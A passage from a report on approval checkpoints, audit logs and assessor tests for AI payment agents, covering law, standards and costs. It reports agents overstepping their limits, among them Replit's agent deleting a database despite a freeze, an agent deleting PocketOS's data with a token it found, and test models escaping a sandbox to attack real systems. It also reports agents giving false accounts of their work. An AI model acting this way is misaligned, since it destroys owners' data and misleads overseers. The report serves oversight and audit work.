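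Once the duties apply, a breach can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### The logging standards

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers can also show compliance in other ways.

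The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date, reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. Lagonsin (2026), in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*, reports that the British edition, BS EN 18286, came out in July. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are made.

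Two unfinished standards deal with logging. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers how to log events in any AI system, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, connects logging to Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The planned publication dates are 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*) and 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). If both dates hold, providers of stand-alone systems will have about six months to adapt.

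*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German technology association VDE, summarizes the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 clause by clause. Under the draft, a system logs events during routine operation, when automatic monitoring detects something, and when a person intervenes. Entries include times, component identifiers, error details and, "where privacy permits", user IDs. A reviewer's override would therefore be logged, though possibly without the reviewer's identity. The draft does not set a fixed log format. For storage, VDE mentions backups and rules about who can read, write or delete entries, but no particular cryptographic method.

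Judging by its contents page, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18229-1, devotes most of its main chapter to which events to log. Storage, retention, protection and privacy together take up less than a page. AESIA's guide of December 2025 listed the draft as a standard on "logging, transparency and human oversight", but the May version covers only logging. It is written for organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service, so it offers deployers little help with staffing a checkpoint.

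### NIST and ISO controls

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems. It predates today's AI agents, but several of its controls closely match human approval checkpoints and tamper-evident audit trails. Federal agencies select controls based on whether a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Private companies can adopt the catalogue voluntarily or agree to it in a contract.

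AC-5 requires an organisation to identify which duties it must separate and set access rights accordingly. In its explanation of the control, NIST adds that people who administer access rights should not also administer audit functions. AC-5 applies to moderate-impact and high-impact systems.

At every impact level, NIST's AU-9 control requires organisations to protect the audit trail from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when they detect any of these. For high-impact systems, organisations must also protect the trail's integrity cryptographically and store it on a physically separate system. Suppliers wrongly attribute the cryptographic requirement to the AI Act. Write-once storage and a second person's consent to deletions are optional.

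AU-10, which NIST likewise reserves for high-impact systems, requires irrefutable evidence that a person, "or process acting on behalf of an individual", performed certain actions chosen by the organisation. The quoted wording fits an AI agent well. A signature from Maria Keller's own device would be such evidence for her approval, and the company needs similar evidence for the agent's request. The catalogue's closest equivalent to a checkpoint is an addition to control AC-3 that requires two people to authorise an action, but none of the standard selections of controls includes it.

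ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation governs its use of AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets it. Control A.6.2.8 in the standard's annex requires the organisation to decide when its AI systems should keep event logs, and at least to keep them while a system is in use. The guidance on responsible use includes human reviewers with the authority to overrule the system. An organisation can exclude an annex control if it justifies this in writing. A certificate therefore shows that the organisation has a process for deciding about logs and reviewers, not that a reviewer approves large payments. Europe has not finished adopting the standard, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* gives January 2028 as the planned date.

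### How US broker-dealers keep records

Securities firms have been subject to strict record-keeping rules for much longer. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. They must keep ledgers and similar records for six years, and customer orders and business communications for three. All of these records must be easily accessible for the first two years. The rule also covers emails that an AI agent sends to customers about the firm's business.

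From 1997, the rule required firms that kept these records electronically to use write-once storage. Since January 2023, firms have been able to use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail instead. The trail must record every modification and deletion, when each happened and, where applicable, who made it, and must preserve enough information to re-create the original record.

A hash chain alone would not meet that last condition. Suppose an agent emails a share recommendation on Monday and an employee changes the stored email on Friday. A hash chain could reveal the change, but the firm would also need Monday's text, because the SEC wants an examiner to be able to read the original. The SEC leaves the technique to the firm, so an ordinary system that keeps every earlier version could satisfy the condition without any hashes.

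The rule applies only to records the SEC requires, so an agent's searches and discarded drafts are not automatically covered. It also calls for an audit trail that identifies the "individual" behind a change. If an agent alters a record, a careful firm would log both the agent and the employee on whose authority it acted.

### Guidance written for agents

Guidance written for agents covers approvals in more detail than any of these laws, but it is voluntary. The framework for agentic AI from Singapore's regulator IMDA calls for limiting risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It advises requiring approval for irreversible payments, which is much closer to a rule for the invoice company than Article 14 is. Ignoring the framework is not in itself an offence, but a company remains liable under ordinary law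 for what its agents do.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus has even less formal weight. It may influence later standards, but an assessor cannot fail a company for departing from it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe it as a scientific agreement on research priorities, "not a policy document". It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for these principles varies considerably, and that no single party can make agents trustworthy because developers, deployers and cloud companies each control part of the system.

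| Source | Duty | Addressee | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logging of relevant events; minimum fields for remote biometric identification | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding law | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone); 2 August 2028 (in products) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design that lets people monitor, override and stop the system; two-person check of biometric matches | Providers; deployers for the two-person check | Binding law | Same dates |
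| AI Act, Article 19 | Keep logs for at least six months | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding law | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Assign competent overseers, monitor, suspend use if there is a risk, keep logs for at least six months | Deployers of high-risk systems | Binding law | Same dates |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Common methods for logging events | Mainly providers | Voluntary; final draft in June 2026 | European edition planned for June 2027 |
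| prEN 18229-1 | Logging that meets Article 12 | Mainly providers | Voluntary; draft | Planned for May 2027 |
| NIST SP 800-53: AC-5, AU-9, AU-10 | Separate duties, protect the audit trail, prove who acted | US federal agencies | Binding on agencies according to impact level; otherwise voluntary or by contract | In force |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Manage AI use, including event logs | Organisations that adopt it | Voluntary; certification available | Since 2023 |
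| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Keep records for three or six years, in write-once storage or with an audit trail that can re-create the original | US broker-dealers | Binding law | In force; audit-trail option since January 2023 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Human approval at significant steps, technical controls | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary | 2026 |
| Singapore Consensus, companion report | Ten principles, including auditability and human oversight | Developers, deployers and cloud companies | No legal force | July 2026 |

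## How the two mechanisms reduce an organisation's risk

The invoice company cannot learn how much money the controls will save just by complying with these rules. Checkpoints make losses rarer, and an audit trail reduces the cost of each loss because the company finds the error sooner, identifies the cause faster and has a better chance of getting the money back.

On its own, a log prevents harm only through deterrence. An employee who knows that every approval is recorded under the approver's name may hesitate to approve a friend's inflated invoice. The company should not expect the log to deter the AI agent in the same way, because the agent has no job to lose.

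Early detection matters most when an error repeats. Suppose a fault makes the agent pay each working day's 900-euro delivery charge twice. If someone compares the audit trail with the delivery records every evening, the company has 900 euros to recover when the error is found, compared with about 18,000 euros if the same check happens only at the end of the month.

Organisations can also use the trail to settle disputes over who authorised a task. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their recorder partly for cases in which one organisation's agent delegates a task to another's, the task causes harm, and the organisations disagree about whether anyone had authorised it.

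### The calculation for a whole deployment

The share of expected loss that a checkpoint removes is roughly

share of loss removed = coverage × catch rate

Coverage is the share of actions requiring review that reach the checkpoint. Suppose the company expects to lose 100,000 euros a year through payments that its rules require a person to review, and that 95% of those payments reach a reviewer.

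| Catch rate | Share of loss removed | Yearly loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 12.9% | about 87,000 euros |
| 50% | 47.5% | 52,500 euros |
| 89% | 84.6% | about 15,500 euros |

The 50% is the company's own guess. The other two rates are those of human testers and a classifier in Anthropic's coding study, so they illustrate the effect but do not predict results for invoices.

By the same formula, closing the last 5% gap in coverage would save only another 680 euros a year at the lowest catch rate, but 4,450 at the highest. A company with inattentive reviewers should therefore improve the reviewing first.

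The calculation assumes that payments which bypass the checkpoint are no riskier than the rest. If the 5% that bypass it carry half the expected loss, a catch rate of 89% still leaves an expected loss of 55,500 euros. Organisations should therefore weight coverage by expected loss, because counting payments would still give 95% coverage and understate the risk.

The audit trail works on whatever loss remains. If it helps the company recover a share r of that loss, then

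remaining loss = expected loss × (1 − coverage × catch rate) × (1 − r)

With a catch rate of 13.6% and a recovery share of 30%, the trail saves about 26,000 euros, twice as much as the checkpoint. With a catch rate of 89%, the trail saves about 4,600 euros. The 30% is invented, and the share may be close to zero for a payment to a fraudster. But when reviewers miss most harmful payments, the trail is worth more than the checkpoint if it recovers more than about 15% of what gets through.

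### Replit, July 2025

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalogue of agent incidents, attributes 27 incidents to unchecked authority, meaning that the agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require. Another 25 involved a wrong target, such as the wrong recipient or amount. The agent broke an explicit rule from its user in only 8. Reported incidents are not a random sample, but these counts suggest that missing limits cause more incidents than disobedience does.

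A well-known case of a broken rule involved Replit's coding agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out the agent and had declared a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) adds that Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission. The approval rule was therefore only an instruction that no software enforced.

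Much of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's answers to Lemkin's questions. Those answers were a poor substitute for an audit trail. The agent said a rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data manually. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data could have been lost permanently.

Other agents' accounts have been no more reliable. Among the incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that mention how the agent reacted, 68% describe an agent that carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% the agent recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

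Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Database separation and the planning mode limit what the agent can do instead of adding an approval step. Such limits are often the stronger remedy because they work even when a tired reviewer would have approved a harmful action.

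### PocketOS, April 2026

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had been working on a routine task in a test environment. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the company's founder, explains that the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do this, it called Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete production data.

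Railway's API had no checkpoint. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side, Abdelwahab writes that a person who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request through the API took effect at once. Crane writes that Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both told the agent to avoid destructive actions, but neither stopped it.

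Both sides quote the same command but disagree about the tokens Railway offered. Crane says every token had unlimited permissions, whereas Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, though the website did not make the choice obvious. The agent also wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken, but it did so afterwards, in answer to a question. The command and the token's permissions are a much firmer basis for an investigation.

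Poor information also delayed the repair. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day rebuilding customers' bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway had separate disaster backups, but the deletion had made backups look unavailable on its website. The data has since been recovered, as *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) also reports.

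Crane wanted a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. Railway instead extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. The delay would have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. It would help much less if nobody noticed a deletion until the following week.

### Amazon's missing second approver

In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service that shows customers their costs went down in one region. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers had not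 needed it in this case.

Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual work. According to The Decoder, it also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. These accounts can be reconciled because an agent with an engineer's permissions can do whatever the engineer can, so a mistake in the engineer's permissions also gives the agent the wrong limits. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which restores the second approver. Its internal report on the incident does not let outsiders determine whether the agent or the engineer made the decisive mistake.

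### Logs that nobody read

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which records existed but nobody read them. Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills on fictional targets and had told the models they had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access, and in six test runs they broke into the real systems of three organisations. In one run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

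The earliest of these incidents dates from April 2026. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar escape, and by the next day had used its records to identify all three incidents among 141,006 runs. However, nobody had looked for up to three months, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything either.

These were tests of models without the usual safeguards, not a customer's deployment. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that its production safeguards, including those in auto mode, would have added a layer of defence. It has promised to monitor test records more continuously. The invoice company could make the same improvement by having someone compare the audit trail with the bank statement every week and sign the result.

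### Records that insiders could alter

The Horizon scandal at the British Post Office shows the danger of trusting a record that insiders can change. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local branches, largely on evidence from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. People went to prison, lost their homes and in some cases killed themselves. In 2019 the High Court found, in *Bates v Post Office*, that software faults could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the branch knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds of the convictions in 2024, and compensation has passed £1 billion. A tamper-evident log would have exposed later changes to the accounts, but not errors in what the software first recorded.

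### Measured benefits

The closest data on losses come from fraud by employees. *Occupational Fraud 2024*, by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 1,921 cases. The examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 32% of them, and someone overriding existing controls in another 19%. The report links several controls, such as surprise audits, to smaller median losses, but it gives no separate figure for separation of duties.

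These are correlations. An employer that carries out surprise audits probably also has more staff and better managers, who may account for part of the difference. The data also cover only frauds that happened and were discovered, so they cannot show how many frauds a second approver prevented. They make separation of duties a reasonable precaution but do not give the invoice company a percentage to use in its calculation.

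There is better evidence that the form of a record affects whether a claim succeeds. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an agent's provider makes specific promises, such as never paying a merchant outside an approved list, and deposits money to back each one. The harness records every tool call and approval, and sends the user a signed hash of the record as it grows. A user who suspects a broken promise files a claim with a deposit, and an independent verifier checks the record. If the provider cannot produce a matching record within three days, the user wins the claim.

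Across three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Many misses occurred because the user's permission appeared only in a conversation. When Hua and colleagues changed the harness to record permissions and security-relevant details as separate, structured entries, detection rose to 79.8%, while the false alarm rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. These results depend on the provider installing the recorder honestly and on the agent being unable to bypass it. Each promise also has a fixed payout, which may be far less than the user's loss.

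### Insurance and liability

If an agent bought from a provider makes a bad payment, the company using it will probably bear most of the loss. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 limit liability to twelve months of fees, with exceptions. Under such a cap, a company that pays 500 euros a month could recover at most 6,000 euros, even if the agent had sent 62,000 euros to the wrong account. The provider may also hold the logs that the company needs to support its claim.

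Insurance may not cover the remaining risk. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most policyholders had not checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warns that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

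*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and that AI agents have made that definition uncertain again. At PocketOS, an agent the company was using deleted the data with a valid token, so a cyber policy that covers only unauthorised access might not pay for the loss.

A checkpoint does not guarantee a lower premium either. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could lead insurers to assess and price risks differently as human safeguards become less effective. This is a forecast and does not list insurers' requirements, so the invoice company should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers an agent's authorised but mistaken payments, and which controls are conditions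 of cover. It should also describe its own controls accurately. If it declares that a person approves every payment above 50,000 euros and its audit trail later shows that 5% of them went through unreviewed, the insurer may have grounds to dispute a claim.

### What the controls cost

Approval takes staff time and delays payments. At 3 euros a review, checking all 24,000 of the company's yearly invoices would cost 72,000 euros. If those invoices carried an expected loss of 100,000 euros and reviewers caught 13.6% of it, the company would spend 72,000 euros to save 13,600. Delay can cost more than the review itself. Some suppliers offer a 2% discount for payment within ten days, and missing it on a 62,000-euro invoice would cost 1,240 euros, about as much as 400 reviews.

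False assurance is harder to see in the accounts. If management believes its checkpoint has a catch rate of 89% when the true rate is 13.6%, it will expect to lose about 15,500 euros a year but actually lose about 87,000. If it also gives the agent more freedom because a reviewer is there, a resulting increase of about 15% in the expected loss would cancel the checkpoint's entire benefit at the true catch rate.

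The audit trail creates a risk of its own by collecting invoices, bank accounts, screenshots and employees' decisions in one place, so an intruder no longer has to search several systems. The Flight Recorder uses a separate key for each event, but anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for instance through a subpoena, can read every event in it.

A good record can also help the other side in court. If the steel supplier sues, it may obtain entries showing that the harness flagged a changed account and that the reviewer approved the payment four seconds later. Keeping fewer records, which some companies may consider safer, is also risky because the missing entries might have shown that the company followed its rules. Deleting records once a dispute has begun can also bring penalties. A retention period that the company sets in advance and applies to every payment is easier to defend.

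### Blame for the reviewer

When a checkpoint fails, the audit trail will contain the name of the person who clicked "approve". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but in Elish's analogy the operator takes the blame and the technology's reputation is protected. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' and pilots' errors and paid less attention to the systems that had left them badly informed.

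An approval screen can put a finance employee in the same position. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share oversight, but that in practice nearly all of it falls on users, who have almost none of the tools to do it well. Suppose Maria Keller approves a fraudulent invoice at the end of a day with 200 requests. Other people chose the threshold that produced those requests, designed the screen and gave the agent access to the bank.

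The company may also learn very little about the reviewer from her mistake. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the testers approved the dangerous command. Before the company disciplines a reviewer, it should find out what the screen showed, how many requests the person had handled that day, and how often colleagues catch a similar planted case. If most of them miss it too, the manager who set up the checkpoint is more responsible than the reviewer.

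## How an assessor verifies the controls

An assessor who had no part in building the system, such as an internal auditor or an outside accountant, can check whether the checkpoint at Maria Keller's employer works before a loss occurs. The assessor needs to answer three questions separately: whether the control would stop or record a bad payment if it worked as planned, whether it is running in the live system, and whether it has worked throughout a period, such as the last twelve months. For example, the rule that holds payments above 50,000 euros may be well designed even though a developer switched it off in March. Or it may have been on all year while one in twenty large payments reached the bank by another route.

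Special Publication 800-53A (NIST, 2022), a companion to NIST's catalogue of security controls, sets out how assessors should verify that an organisation has implemented its controls and that the controls meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. Its three methods are *examine*, *interview* and *test*. Examining includes reading documents, inspecting settings and watching people work. Interviewing means holding discussions to clarify something or locate evidence. Testing means running a mechanism under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do.

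An assessor can largely judge from documents and interviews whether a control's design is sound. Confirming that the control is installed requires inspecting the live settings and running tests, and only records from the whole period under review can show that it kept working. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* distinguishes reading a description of a mechanism from inspecting the mechanism itself. It also grades assessments by rigour, from a quick look for obvious errors to a thorough analysis. Controls on an agent that can empty a bank account should receive the thorough analysis.

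Accountants make a related distinction in SOC 2 reports on service providers' controls. A type 1 report gives an opinion on the description and design of the controls on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and results. Only a type 2 report addresses the third question, and only for the controls the auditor tested.

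### Listing agents, credentials and routes

The assessor first needs an inventory of agents and their access, because testing the payment tool shows little if the agent has another way to pay. The project team's list is a starting point, but the team may have forgotten some entries, so the assessor should compare it with the bank's list of users and access keys, the cloud provider's list of tokens, the service accounts in the login system, and the bills from model providers. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management. An agent that appears on a bill but not on the team's list probably has no owner.

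For each credential, the assessor records what it can do, who or what can read it, and when it expires. The assessor should get this information from the provider's settings or by trying the credential in a test account. At PocketOS, the founder had created the token used in the incident without knowing that it could delete production data, and so would have given an honest but wrong answer in an interview.

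The invoice agent might have five routes to a payment:

- It calls the payment tool.
- It runs a command on the server with the bank's key.
- It logs in to the bank's website through a browser.
- It changes an account number in the supplier file, and a later payment goes there.
- It emails an accountant and asks for an urgent transfer.

Only the payment tool leads to the checkpoint, so the company has to close every other route to a payment or put a control on it. For example, an accountant who receives an urgent request from the agent needs to know to treat it as an unapproved invoice. IMDA recommends finding such routes by taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted data can move through the system. Here the assessor would start with an email from a stranger and follow its contents to every place where they could influence a payment.

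### Taking the model out of the test

IMDA's May 2026 case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, advises companies to enforce approval through system controls where possible, not through the prompt. To check this, the assessor can replace the language model in a test copy with a short script that immediately calls the payment tool for 62,000 euros. If the harness holds the call, the checkpoint does not depend on the model's cooperation. Asking the real agent to pay without approval is a weaker test, because the agent may refuse and leave the checkpoint untested.

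The assessor then uses the agent's own credentials to call the bank's test service directly, and the call should fail. IMDA likewise tells companies to attempt forbidden actions before deployment.

An assessor can scan the source code to find other places to look. Nian and colleagues explain that, before anyone runs the agent, a scan can find an email tool that lacks an approval step or structured logging. Their scanner produced 617 security findings in six prominent open-source agent projects, and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These findings do not prove that an approval would fail, but each is a reason to test the tool involved.

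None of this establishes what the live system does. The assessor has to compare the live system's software versions and approval rules with those of the test copy. The assessor also has to read the history of changes, because the comparison won't show that somebody disabled a rule for an afternoon months earlier and then restored it.

### Following one payment

Next, the assessor follows one payment through every system it touched. For invoice 5120, the assessor collects the supplier's email, the purchase order, the delivery record, the call that the agent proposed, the rule that applied, the request as Keller saw it, her signed approval, the call that ran, the ledger entry, and the bank's record with reference 77120. The amount and account should agree at each step. The assessor also checks the order of events, because a payment that left at 14:33 and was approved at 14:35 had no approval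 when it was sent.

The assessor also watches Keller handle a real request and asks what she would do if the account number had changed and nobody at the supplier answered the phone. She might say that she approves such payments late in the month because suppliers complain. The assessor would then know that the company's practice differs from its written procedure, and which payments to examine next.

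### Starting from the bank's records

A single payment shows how the process is supposed to run, but not how often it runs that way. To measure that, the assessor needs to sample from a list of all payments. The list should come directly from the bank, because a sample drawn from the agent's log would miss any payment that bypassed the log.

Software can match all 24,000 of the year's payments to the log by reference, amount and account, so the assessor has no reason to sample for this check. Where the bank shows many payments as one debit, the assessor needs the itemised list. Every unmatched item requires an explanation. A bank payment without a log entry may have bypassed the harness, or the recorder may have lost the entry. A log entry for a payment the bank never made may be false. The assessor should also search for several payments to one supplier that are each below 50,000 euros but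 together exceed that amount.

Some checks need a person, such as whether the screen showed the right account and whether the approver had also created the supplier's entry. For these, the assessor can take a random sample. If a share p of the payments fails the check, the chance that n randomly chosen payments contain no failure is about

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5% and n at 59, that chance is 4.8%. So if 59 payments contain no exception, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for n gives

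n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Failure rate to rule out | Sample needed with no exception | Sample needed with one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The assessor has to choose the sample size and define an exception before examining any payments. If one of 59 sampled payments is an exception, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 7.8%. Drawing more payments until the result looks acceptable would invalidate that confidence level.

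The company makes about 240 large payments a year, fewer than the sample size of 299 in the table. At ten minutes each, a person could check all of them in 40 hours, which would leave no sampling error. Sampling is more useful for the nearly 24,000 small payments. The assessor could check 299 of these for a correct log entry and a valid reason for skipping approval.

The calculation is valid only for a random sample from the whole period. An assessor can't draw conclusions about December from fifty-nine payments made in a quiet week in February. The assessor should also pick out cases where something could easily have gone wrong, such as payments made on the last day of a month, just after a software update or during a reviewer's holiday, but must leave these extra cases out of the calculation.

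An assessor can apply the same calculation to suppliers' claims. Nian and colleagues report that their tool Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of attacks, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. They were a curated set, so the result does not extend to other kinds of attack.

### Trying to break the checkpoint

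A bank record can confirm that an approval came before a payment, but the system may still have faults in how it pauses for approval and resumes afterward that have not yet appeared. The assessor can trigger these faults in a test environment connected to a simulated bank.

| What the assessor does | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Rejects the payment | The bank receives nothing, and the log names the person who refused |
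| Leaves the request unanswered | The request expires as a refusal, and the log attributes it to nobody |
| Restarts the server during the pause | The request is still waiting; approval then produces one payment and one ledger entry |
| Changes 62,000 euros to 68,000 after approval | The harness refuses and asks the reviewer again |
| Changes the account but not the amount | The harness refuses and asks again |
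| Submits the same approval twice | The bank receives one payment |
| Disconnects the approval service | The payment waits or fails |
| Fills the log's disk | The payment waits or fails |

The assessor should check each outcome in the simulated bank's records, because an approval screen can display "rejected" even when the payment goes through. The assessor should also watch what the agent does after a rejection. If it splits a rejected payment of 62,000 euros into two payments of 31,000, the company needs a limit on the total.

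Most of these faults, if present, will recur on every run, so one run can reveal them. A single run can miss timing faults, however. Jing's log was complete when one process was writing and lost records only when several wrote at once, so the assessor should also send twenty or more payments together and count the log entries. The company can automate all these tests and repeat them after every change to the agent, its tools or its rules.

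### Planting requests for reviewers

The tests so far show that the harness follows the reviewer's decisions. To check whether the reviewer notices a bad payment, the company can run seeded tests, in which it plants harmless requests that the reviewer should refuse. One might be an invoice from a real supplier with an unfamiliar bank account, and another might repeat last month's invoice under a new number.

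The component that sends payments must hold the list of planted requests and discard each one after the reviewer's decision, so that an approved one never reaches the bank. Reviewers and the agent must not see the list. Someone outside the finance department should write it and give the assessor a hash of it before the test begins. Otherwise, an employee could later pass off a real fraudulent request as a test.

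The company receives only about 20 large invoices a month. If the assessor planted two bad requests a month, there would be 24 results after a year. If reviewers refused 12 of them, the catch rate would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 71%. More tests would narrow the interval but would also make bad requests even more common than in normal work. At two a month, one request in eleven is already bad, compared with the one in a thousand that the company assumes for real invoices. Reviewers who see bad requests that often will probably look harder than they otherwise would. Even so, a small test can expose a serious problem. If reviewers caught only 2 of 24, the upper end of the interval would be 27%, far below the company's assumption of one half. The assessor also has to count refusals of genuine invoices.

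Ordinary approval data can supplement these tests. LatticeFlow, an AI company that has summarised Singapore's framework as a list of controls, recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. It treats short times as a possible sign of automation bias. A 98% approval rate is plausible for a good agent if reviewers typically spend four minutes on a request and open the purchase order. If they typically spend four seconds, hardly any of them can be comparing account numbers. Long times are weaker evidence of careful review, since reviewers can leave a request open without reading it.

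### Damaging a copy of the log

The assessor takes several copies of last month's log and damages each in one way: changing an amount, deleting an entry, swapping two entries, or cutting off the last hour. Verification should fail for all of them and succeed for an untouched copy. In another copy, the assessor changes an old entry and recomputes every later hash. This copy will pass if verification relies only on the hash chain, but it should fail when checked against a signature or a hash that someone outside the company holds.

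The assessor should run the verification software on their own computer and obtain the public key and the outside hash independently, because an administrator who altered the log could also make the company's dashboard show a passing result. If the company claims to verify its log every night, the assessor can place a damaged copy in the test system and measure how long a person takes to respond.

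A successful check shows only that the entries have not changed, and their content may still be wrong. If the recorder encrypts the content, as Bindschaedler and colleagues' does, the assessor also needs the decryption keys for the sampled payments.

The assessor next asks for the names of everyone who can use the signing key, delete entries, shorten the retention period or close the storage account. An employee with all these powers could rewrite or destroy the log, and the agent's account should have none of them. *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information*, which reproduces NIST's control on audit records, lists read-only access for some privileged users as an optional safeguard. Where deletions need two people's approval, it suggests rotating the pair to reduce the risk of collusion. Settings can differ from the written policy, so the assessor should log in to the test system as an administrator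 and try to delete an entry without a second person's approval.

### Timing a retrieval and a stop

A complete log is of limited use if nobody can find anything in it. The assessor arrives unannounced, picks a payment from eight months ago, and asks who approved it, what that person saw and which rule applied. The assessor then times how long the company takes to produce the entry, decrypt it, open the archived invoice and check the hashes. Someone other than the log's developer should retrieve the record, since the developer may have left by the time of a dispute. The company can set its own target time, but a payment to a fraudster may become impossible to recall within hours.

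The emergency stop needs a similar test. In the test environment, the assessor prepares one task that is running, one waiting for a reviewer, one with an approved payment queued for noon, and one with a payment the bank has already accepted. Then someone orders a stop. Only the accepted payment should go through. After the restart, the harness should request new approvals instead of using the old ones.

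The time from the first alarm to the order matters, and so does the time from the order to the last payment call that the bank accepts. An agent stuck in a loop that sends 900 euros every two seconds would pay out 27,000 euros a minute. The company should repeat the exercise when the person who normally gives the order is on holiday. Zhu and Cai call it an error to treat "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

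### What to accept as evidence

When asked how a control performs, suppliers and project teams often offer proof that it exists. Zhu and Cai distinguish between the two when assessing public sources. A product's availability is evidence that a company deployed an interface, and a technical specification is evidence of how messages should look, but neither shows that the system is reliable. They also want evidence of success beyond the model's own report. The distinction applies to the invoice agent as follows.

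| Claim | Acceptable evidence | Insufficient evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
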